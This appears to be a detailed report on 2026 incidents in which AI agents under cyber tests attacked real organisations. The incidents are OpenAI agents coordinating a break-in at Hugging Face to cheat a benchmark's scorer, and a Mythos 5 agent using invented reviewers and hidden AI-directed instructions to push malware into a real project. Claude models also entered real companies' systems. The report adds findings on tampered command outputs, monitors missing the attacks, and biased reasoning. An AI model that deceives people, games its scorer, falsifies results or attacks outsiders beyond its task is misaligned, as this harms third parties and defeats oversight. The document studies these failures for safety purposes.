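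The board mainly made the attack on Hugging Face faster. On the morning of 11 July, an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal data. After another agent repeated this and posted the method, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR followed on the board took part, some only briefly. Most of 700 independent intruders would have failed, but because these agents shared the method, one success was enough for nearly all of them.

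The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many runs ended at once, including all the central coordinators METR had identified. METR does not know why the runs ended. Hugging Face's defenders cut off the remaining agents the next day, so their response does not explain the earlier slowdown.

### What the agents were after

Everyone who has investigated the case agrees that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym. Many had little chance of passing otherwise. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the flaw that the task specifies. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in its tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

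Accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI's July announcement said they wanted the test solutions, and Hugging Face concluded the same, but METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. On the first evening, within four hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). They could produce the right answer to any task, so they had little need to steal one.

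The agents did not submit these answers because they had read the benchmark's published paper and expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. Agents that had seen an answer called themselves "poisoned". METR understands that OpenAI's version of the benchmark included no such check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully from the first evening, and hundreds of them had no need to break into another company to get around the check.

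METR's account of the motive is more convincing because it is based on the reasoning of agents that joined the attack, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the purpose from what the agents did on its systems. It also explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept going. But it does not cover every case. Greenblatt, the Redwood member of the team, reports that some agents did seek the solution to a particular task, and others sought credentials or computers for the group to use. The agents' written reasoning may also not fully explain why they acted, as Anthropic found in its own test incidents.

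Many agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined anyway. OpenAI partly blames its training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program it could not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also trains models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to channels it had not provided. METR could not test either explanation because the origin of the behaviour was outside its remit.

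### Where the two accounts differ

The outside investigation was narrow in scope. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They answered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response, the extent of the damage, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

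OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the terms of the engagement. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the text notes otherwise. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and editing decisions. The report is therefore more reliable on what the agents did than in its judgments of OpenAI, which are few.

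Another weakness of the investigation is that METR's investigators could not read most of the material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, so the team delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the reviewing agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no evidence that the reviewing agents were lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if they were.

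OpenAI and METR wrote their reports separately, although METR's findings informed OpenAI's. The reports agree on the main events, which is some evidence that the account is accurate because METR worked from the transcripts. They are harder to reconcile on three points.

OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. METR found that they never achieved a general way past the scorer, which was the objective that had brought most of them together. OpenAI's statement is true only of the narrower aims of getting into Hugging Face and downloading benchmark material.

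The reports also disagree about whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which the recorded result of a command was false because an agent had tampered with it. All of these were small tests that were easy to spot, and the preparations for them remained visible. OpenAI may mean that no agent erased or rewrote a record after the fact, which METR did not see either. But the false results were in the transcripts that OpenAI handed over, so its statement is too broad. In both accounts, the agents were almost always trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

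Their third disagreement is about how exceptional the event was. OpenAI calls it "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Yet its report describes agents improvising message boards and reaching the internet from May onwards, and its researchers told METR that the models had a general tendency to build such message channels. Each part of the combination had therefore occurred before, even if the exact combination may have been rare. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one.

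OpenAI also argues that its commercial safeguards would have made a difference. When it retested the models with the instructions and harness it uses in its products, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold in some tests. METR did not examine this claim, but thought the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. These findings are reassuring for customers, but they do not make the next capability test safer, because a laboratory will again want to run it with the filters off.

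### When hosted models refused to help

Safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's forensic work. These models run on the provider's computers, which check each request, and the staff had to include a malicious command in a request to ask what it did.

The filters were working as designed. An investigator who asks what a piece of attack code does sends almost the same text as an attacker who wants to improve it, and a filter that checks only the text cannot reliably tell them apart. Hugging Face did not name the providers or publish the refused requests, so outsiders cannot compare how different companies' filters behaved.

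*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that GLM-5.2, the downloadable model the staff used instead, comes from the Beijing company Z.ai. The model ran on Hugging Face's own hardware, so the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It later used the same model to decode most of the material the agents had encrypted.

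METR's team, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, met the same obstacle inside the company. OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with the team's work on the transcripts until OpenAI provided a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without them, which METR called crucial.

Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to defend, but Hugging Face said its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. Removing the filters for everyone would also help attackers. Providers can instead approve known defenders in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the attack. Approval helps only if an organisation has it before a break-in. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume their tools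 will accept real attack material. A team can test its tools in an afternoon with logs from an old incident.

### Investigations and lawsuits

If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors would have had a straightforward hacking case. On 3 August, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control across the early internet and led to a conviction. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released his program onto other people's computers on purpose, while OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside a test environment. The offences in the act generally require a person to have knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer or sent harmful code to it, so carelessness in running a test is harder to prosecute under the act.

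On the day of Schneier's post, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced that she was leading a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight and transparency". The states also directed OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, including any use of other accounts or services, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). This matters because OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence of what the agents did and what staff knew.

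Alabama went further three weeks later and issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. The headline of the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the event a "massive" data breach. "Massive" fits the amount of access the agents gained better than the amount of data they are known to have opened, which was five customer datasets.

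California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported for the Associated Press that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He argues that this makes the company a public nuisance under state law, meaning something that endangers or obstructs the community at large. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The public broadcaster KQED noted that OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business was tied to an earlier agreement with Bonta.

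OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. At that point the complaint had been filed, and OpenAI had responded only to the press.

Much may depend on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices. OpenAI's technical report contains a good deal of evidence for his claim, above all the decision in June to let the run continue and the restart on 7 July. In OpenAI's favour, agents had not broken into another organisation's production systems in any of the earlier episodes the report describes, and the company repaired the flaw it knew about before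 restarting. Pusateri argues that other laboratories face the same problem, and models from other companies had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. This argument is of limited help to OpenAI, because the more widely developers recognised the danger, the harder it is to call the attack a surprise.

Bonta also cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure came too late to show what OpenAI could have foreseen in July. It is more relevant to his request for a court order, because a judge deciding whether to impose new practices will want to know whether the company's own fixes have worked.

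## An agent under test invents people to push malicious code

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5, a Claude model with restricted access, tried to get malware into a public software project by deceiving the developer in charge. It used false names, and when a stranger warned that its code was malicious, it invented an independent reviewer to contradict him.

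Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack. The attacker tampers with software and waits for the intended victim to install it, so anyone else who installs it may become a victim too. Russian spies got into US government networks this way in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, as Reuters (2026) noted in its report on the AISI case.

### The test and the count

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attackers, with a new, harder version. It tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Each agent had a virtual machine stocked with hacking tools and had to obtain a flag. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download more tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

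Staff later reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other models averaged about nine runs each, too few to rule out the same behavior.

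The total of 19 counts distinct actions, most of which belong to one long line of activity by a single agent. The behaviour AISI found included an agent posing as a human to appeal against the suspension of its account on GitHub, a website where developers publish and collaborate on software. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) nevertheless described all 19 actions as attempts to hack third parties.

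### From a search result to a false reviewer

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. It started to go wrong when Mythos 5 searched the public internet for words connected with the range's fictional setting and happened to find two developers and a project that had nothing to do with AISI. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, one developer's email address also happened to use a domain that the agent had already seen in the test network's records, which made the match look better. Mythos 5 concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically install the project's next release, and that corrupting the release would let it in.

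The agent then read through the two developers' public activity on GitHub, collected their email addresses and opened accounts under invented names. One of its first approaches was a bug report containing hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant the developer might use to read it.

The agent's main approach was to offer help. It submitted a pull request (a proposed change that the project's maintainer can accept or refuse) that fixed a crash but also contained hidden malware. The agent commented that it had done "a quick self-review" and thought the change was ready. Maintainers of small projects often get such offers from strangers, and a working fix is a good reason to accept one.

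The agent also wrote to both developers under false identities. It sent them five file transfers. Two carried malware, and the other three urged the maintainer to accept and release the change. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test*, an article for the software security company Socket, that AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the transfers.

A GitHub user warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent replied that nothing in its change downloaded or ran anything. A few minutes later, a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, claimed to have reviewed the code and called it clean. Brandt was a sockpuppet, a fake account the agent ran to pose as an independent person. The agent had planned the delay so that her comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical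 report. The agent then used its first account to thank her for checking.

When the objections continued, the agent removed the malicious code and edited its earlier posts. It now said the code was left over from private testing, contradicting its earlier claim that there was nothing to find. It also considered returning under another identity, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The maintainer refused the change "for security reasons".

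The remark about timing is the best evidence that the deception was deliberate, because in it the agent explains what the second account was for. It doesn't show whether the agent thought it was deceiving a human, because an agent trying to fool a character in a simulation would have had the same reason to wait a few minutes.

### The student who objected

The user who raised the alarm was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. After more than 20 unsuccessful internship applications, he was looking for projects to contribute to so he would have work to show employers. He came across the change to myNetwork, a program that scans computer networks, and saw that it hid malware. While investigating, he also found the bug report with the hidden instructions.

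Demir told Reuters that the agent's replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him check it, and stood by his warning. He had assumed he was arguing with a human, because his opponent was plainly lying and he did not think an AI could lie to real developers. He learned it was an AI when AISI contacted him.

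Reuters corroborated his story with archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, and GitHub confirmed that it had suspended the fake accounts. The deception is therefore better documented than anything in the 2025 espionage campaign, whose victims have not spoken publicly. AISI and Anthropic are still the only sources for the prompts and the agent's reasoning.

His account also corrects the impression left by AISI's first summary, which credited a human maintainer with catching the code. The maintainer made the decision only after a warning from Demir, who had no role in the project. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed the malware without help.

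When Demir ran the code in an isolated environment, the agent could briefly run commands there, but it retrieved no credentials and did not get out. If he had run the code directly on his own computer, as a less careful developer might, the agent could have gained a foothold on that machine. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

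AISI's own discovery of the activity also depended partly on luck. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If it had told the same lies over an ordinary connection, AISI might have taken longer to notice. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and no system was checking the agents' actions as they happened.

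### Agents that shared accounts

Other Mythos 5 runs involved less deception but had more direct effects. In one, code the agent planted ran inside at least 53 temporary containers that GitHub operates. AISI found no sign that the code escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's own systems.

The same agent left an access key for its GitHub account in a public place. AISI had meant to keep the runs separate, but agents in other runs found the key and took over the account. They used a shared repository to leave each other instructions, much as OpenAI's agents had used their message board. In the main run, Mythos 5 also told the next AI agent that its pull request had already been approved, in a message that looked like an automated notice.

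The cooperation was on a far smaller scale than at OpenAI, but it shows that separate virtual machines do not isolate agents from one another if the agents can all write to the same public website.

### How far the test's design explains it

A mistake in the instructions was partly to blame. AISI gave agents on the harder range the prompt for the easier one. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, this prompt barred the agents from the machine they should have used to enter the network. An agent that obeyed had no legitimate way to succeed, which was also true of many of the ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on. AISI's standing instructions also told agents not to give up if a first approach failed.

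AISI does not accept the faulty prompt as a full explanation, because some agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task. This is a good argument about unsanctioned actions in general but a weaker one about the sockpuppets, because both of the worst runs had the faulty prompt, which may explain why they went as far as they did. Even so, the agents in those runs could have reported that the task was impossible.

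Open internet access made the attack possible. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI hadn't limited the agents' network connection, and thought that with the classifiers also off, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". He is right that AISI took an obvious risk, and AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider that risk as models improved. But access alone doesn't explain why an agent invented a reviewer, since all 122 runs had internet access and AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of them.

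AISI had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. It says it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, needed these instructions. A later AISI experiment, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much difference a ban would have made. It recreated the main run from the moment before the agent submitted its malicious change.

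When the record of a run grows too long for a model to process, the harness replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers edited this summary and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system simulating the outside world's responses so that nothing reached the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developers were real and had no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

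The researchers stress those three, since an agent that sometimes ignores a direct prohibition is hard to trust. The agent obeyed in the other 22 trials. A plain order therefore stopped most of the attacks that information about the developers had not stopped, so the missing ban was probably an important cause. The trials cannot show what a ban at the start of the real test would have done, because they began after the agent had chosen its target, and the prohibition appeared in its notes rather than its original instructions.

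### Whether the agent thought the people were real

In August AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent's reasoning sometimes treated its surroundings as real and sometimes as part of the test. Mythos 5's own summaries made the confusion worse because they described the developers as "personas" and one of their email accounts as simulated, and an agent working from such notes sees the labels without the reasoning behind them.

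Järviniemi and colleagues removed those labels in all their trials and also asked the model directly about the attack. After about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and it still attacked when it had a task to finish.

The researchers also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise because the project contained a settings file for Claude Code, a tool that many human developers use. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes the conclusion.

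All the invalid arguments supported the answer that would let the attack continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own test incidents in September. The pattern is somewhat weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it appears, because the maintainer was in fact real. A model had sound arguments for saying so and would need bad ones only to claim that the maintainer was not real.

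A better sign of bias is that Mythos 5 grew surer of a convenient conclusion while the evidence mostly pointed against it. As the attack went on, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another Claude model, Opus 5, judged the evidence that Mythos 5 had met along the way. Opus 5 found that this evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 trials, and favoured a link in only one.

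The trials show that clear information about real people often failed to change what the agent did, but they don't prove that Mythos 5 knew it was deceiving a human being. What a model says when questioned may differ from what guides it during a task, and the researchers had no independent way to check its reasoning. The original run also contained text refusing to continue, which could be mistaken for a moral objection by the agent. AISI thinks the text came from a different model, which was used to summarise the agent's reasoning.

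This also makes such behaviour harder to catch by reading an agent's reasoning. In a separate incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, and Anthropic found that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed it because the model's reasoning made the action look acceptable.

### Whether other models do the same

To test whether the July attack was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. Each exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts and gave the model a chance to attack someone outside the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malware to an outsider and, for trials where it did not, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

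| Model | Tried to deliver malware | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

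AISI designed the exercises to resemble the conditions of the incident, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would do this in an ordinary test. In July, the model took unsanctioned actions of any kind in only 21% of its runs. The differences between models are more informative. On the same exercises, their rates ranged from zero to 60%, so the model matters as well as the test design.

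The low scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 never delivered malware, but mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might do so if the attack were easier. The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that the exercise was an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of trials. AISI cannot tell whether the newer models are safer or better at recognising tests.

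GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite difficulty, because in 89% of its trials it correctly stated that the responses from its tools were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they may be weak evidence of how it would treat people it believed were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such attacks as evidence of a problem anyway, since in July Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real.

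AISI suspects that training is the underlying cause. Rewarding a model for completing tasks may also reward reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows the task to continue. AISI does not know in detail how the companies train their models, so it offers this only as a hypothesis.

### Changes at AISI and the outside review

After the incident, AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, having tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests while they run and revised how it designs them. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These measures address the weaknesses AISI had identified in its own practice,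 though the monitoring will have to rely on an agent's actions rather than its explanation of them.

Anthropic published its assessment on 23 October, the same day as AISI's alignment study. Anthropic called the study independent, although the two groups had worked closely together and exchanged findings. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, which had examined the Hugging Face case, carry out an outside review. By October, AISI was giving METR the transcripts, and the review was still to come.

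## Claude, Gemini and Meta models enter real companies' systems during tests

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. In other tests during 2026, Claude, Gemini and a Meta model got online because of mistakes in the set-up and broke into real companies' systems. All these break-ins have been linked to Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Anthropic has described its four incidents at length and released the transcript of the most worrying one. Google and Meta have disclosed much less.

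### Seven runs against real systems

Anthropic's incidents took place between January and July 2026. In each run, a Claude model worked alone on a capture-the-flag exercise that Irregular had built.

| Model | What it entered | Harm | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (one run) | An outside party's machine | Collected credentials, changed settings, read one person's information | Used up its budget |
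| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user data, deleted a user account | Lost access, in the run studied most closely |
| Internal research model (one run) | One company's online application | Downloaded files, installed a remote-control script | Recognised a real company and stopped |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | A security company's live database | Published malware that 15 outside systems installed | Session timed out |

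At least three of the four attacks began after the assigned task had gone wrong. The test environment shut down the research model's target machine after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 cut itself off from its target by misconfiguring the network. It identified what had happened and tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. It tried to stop seven more times during the run.

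A working way to abandon the task might have prevented both attacks. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with an added instruction saying it could abandon an impossible task without penalty. The model quit every time, within four turns of losing its target.

Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on the fictional company before it came across the real one. In July, Anthropic considered the impact on the real company the most serious it had found, because the four runs had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded every user's email address and deleted an account.

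Mythos 5 planned to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and having the target install it. It spent most of the run trying to open an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When it finally published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One of these companies leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's database.

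PyPI's public records provide an independent check on part of Anthropic's account. The journalist Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, looked up the package there and found that a user created it on 18 July, that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes, and that it had 19 downloads that day. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's account of 15 systems and removal in under an hour, since one system can download a package more than once. Hakan could check this only because someone else had already worked out the package's name, which Anthropic had withheld.

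### How Anthropic found them

Anthropic started looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. Within a day it had found three of them among 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. They were evidently easy to find, yet the earliest dated from April. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". For most tests it had run automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts.

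The search missed the oldest incident, which involved Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that had also been online. The attack went unreported for about seven months, until staff noticed these runs in August while gathering records that METR, an outside reviewer, had requested.

The first search covered only the runs that Anthropic believed could have been online, but the incidents had happened because the company was wrong about which machines were online. The second search therefore started from about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

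That result makes further incidents of this size unlikely in the records searched, but milder ones could remain, and Claude's review could have missed something. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was hidden, because the reasoning had led it to classify the environment as simulated. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 case, so its reviewer did not make the same mistake there.

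The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on who has searched and how. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A developer or tester that has published no such search may have had no incidents, or may have unread transcripts of attacks. Victims cannot be relied on to report incidents, since those Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

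### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up. Claude had been told that there was no internet access, so it had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three in that report, had stopped when it realised its target was real. Even then, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 had gone too far in trying to get its package published.

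By 31 August, Anthropic was describing the incidents as a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment, though it left open how much the models had understood. It called the alignment failures "motivated reasoning" and "recklessness". On 9 September it renamed the first "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. "Recklessness" means continuing with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still thinks that isolating the machines properly would have prevented all four incidents.

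The July diagnosis relied on what the models had written. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it encountered gave the date as 2026. Someone reading only the transcript could take this for an honest mistake. To test whether the stated belief had guided the model, Anthropic needed to change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changed.

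It did this by resampling, much as AISI later did with its own case. In resampling, researchers edit a transcript at a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times, and another AI system classifies the results. If a model attacks because it thinks the target is fake, it should attack less often when given evidence that the target is real. If the rate stays the same, the stated belief probably did not drive the attack.

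In replays of the test, the researchers added signs that the systems were real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet had a strong effect. In those replays, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

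Mythos 5 apparently could act on the distinction between real and simulated systems, but it would stop only when nearly certain that the systems were real. That fits biased reasoning better than an honest mistake or complete indifference to whether the victims were real.

Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at different points to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model chose its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, even though it had gathered more evidence that the internet it was using was real.

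Separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of the original model's actions one at a time, and judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labelled such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. This comparison overstates the model's bias, because the copies were answering a direct question, while the original model could ignore the matter and did so 27% of the time. The copies also lacked the earlier context that had led the original model to expect a simulation, so the gap does show that context affected how the model read the evidence.

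**The internal research model.** The replays undermined the most reassuring finding of July, that this model backed off after recognising a real company. When Anthropic restarted the run from the point of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome may have been luck. Anthropic points out that a low chance of stopping can add up over a long run. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are closely linked, it might never stop.

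In this case, the model's belief about whether the situation was real affected its behavior. It always backed off when researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never did when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one. The model had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not, but when asked afterwards, it described its reasoning in every reply as at least partly biased.

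Opus 4.7 correctly identified the website as real, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part because the exercise network could reach the site. It continued against the site in 69% of replays, and in about 67% after a record was added showing that the business was long established. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of those replays only read from the site without changing anything. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, the model acknowledged every time that nobody had.

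Anthropic has not run these experiments on the early Opus 4.6. The model's original reasoning never described the environment as simulated, but it treated other people's machines as part of the exercise 87% of the time.

The models also tended to continue what they had started. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it read, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This is a problem for any safeguard that consists of instructions at the start of a run lasting 10 hours or more. It also limits what resampling can establish, because a model given a long record of attacking may behave worse than one starting afresh. In the longer replays, another Claude model invented the responses from the outside world, which may also have affected behaviour.

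Anthropic learned little from its attempts to read the models' internal states. One tool describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Its descriptions suggested that the environment was real at 19% of the points where Mythos 5 called it simulated. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. The replays are stronger evidence because they measure what the model does, but they cannot show what it believed in July.

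### How often newer models cause severe harm

Anthropic then built simulated exercises that recreated parts of its own incidents and of the AISI case. The exercises could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. The researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malware, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

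Anthropic gives several reasons not to read these figures as forecasts. An AI system ran the exercises and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear limits. The models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that the environment or the people in it were fake.

AISI's exercises gave much lower rates for the two newer models, 1% or less. The absolute rates evidently depend on how the test is built. Mythos 5 did far worse than its successors in both sets of exercises, so that comparison is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

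The improvement is less clear when the comparison includes older models. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 caused severe harm in 21% and 22% of runs, less often than the two newest models, although versions of both older models had attacked real systems. A low rate in a simulation is therefore weak reassurance if developers run a model thousands of times. Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 performed worst across all its replications. In a separate set of Anthropic's coding tasks, however, the older Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its test environment in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

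Anthropic thinks training explains much of the difference, based partly on its experience with Mythos 5. It trained two versions of the model and rewarded one for accepting failure on tasks that had been made impossible. It released the other version, which had not practised on those tasks, because employees found it more usable. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 practised on a wider range of such alignment tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), was about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

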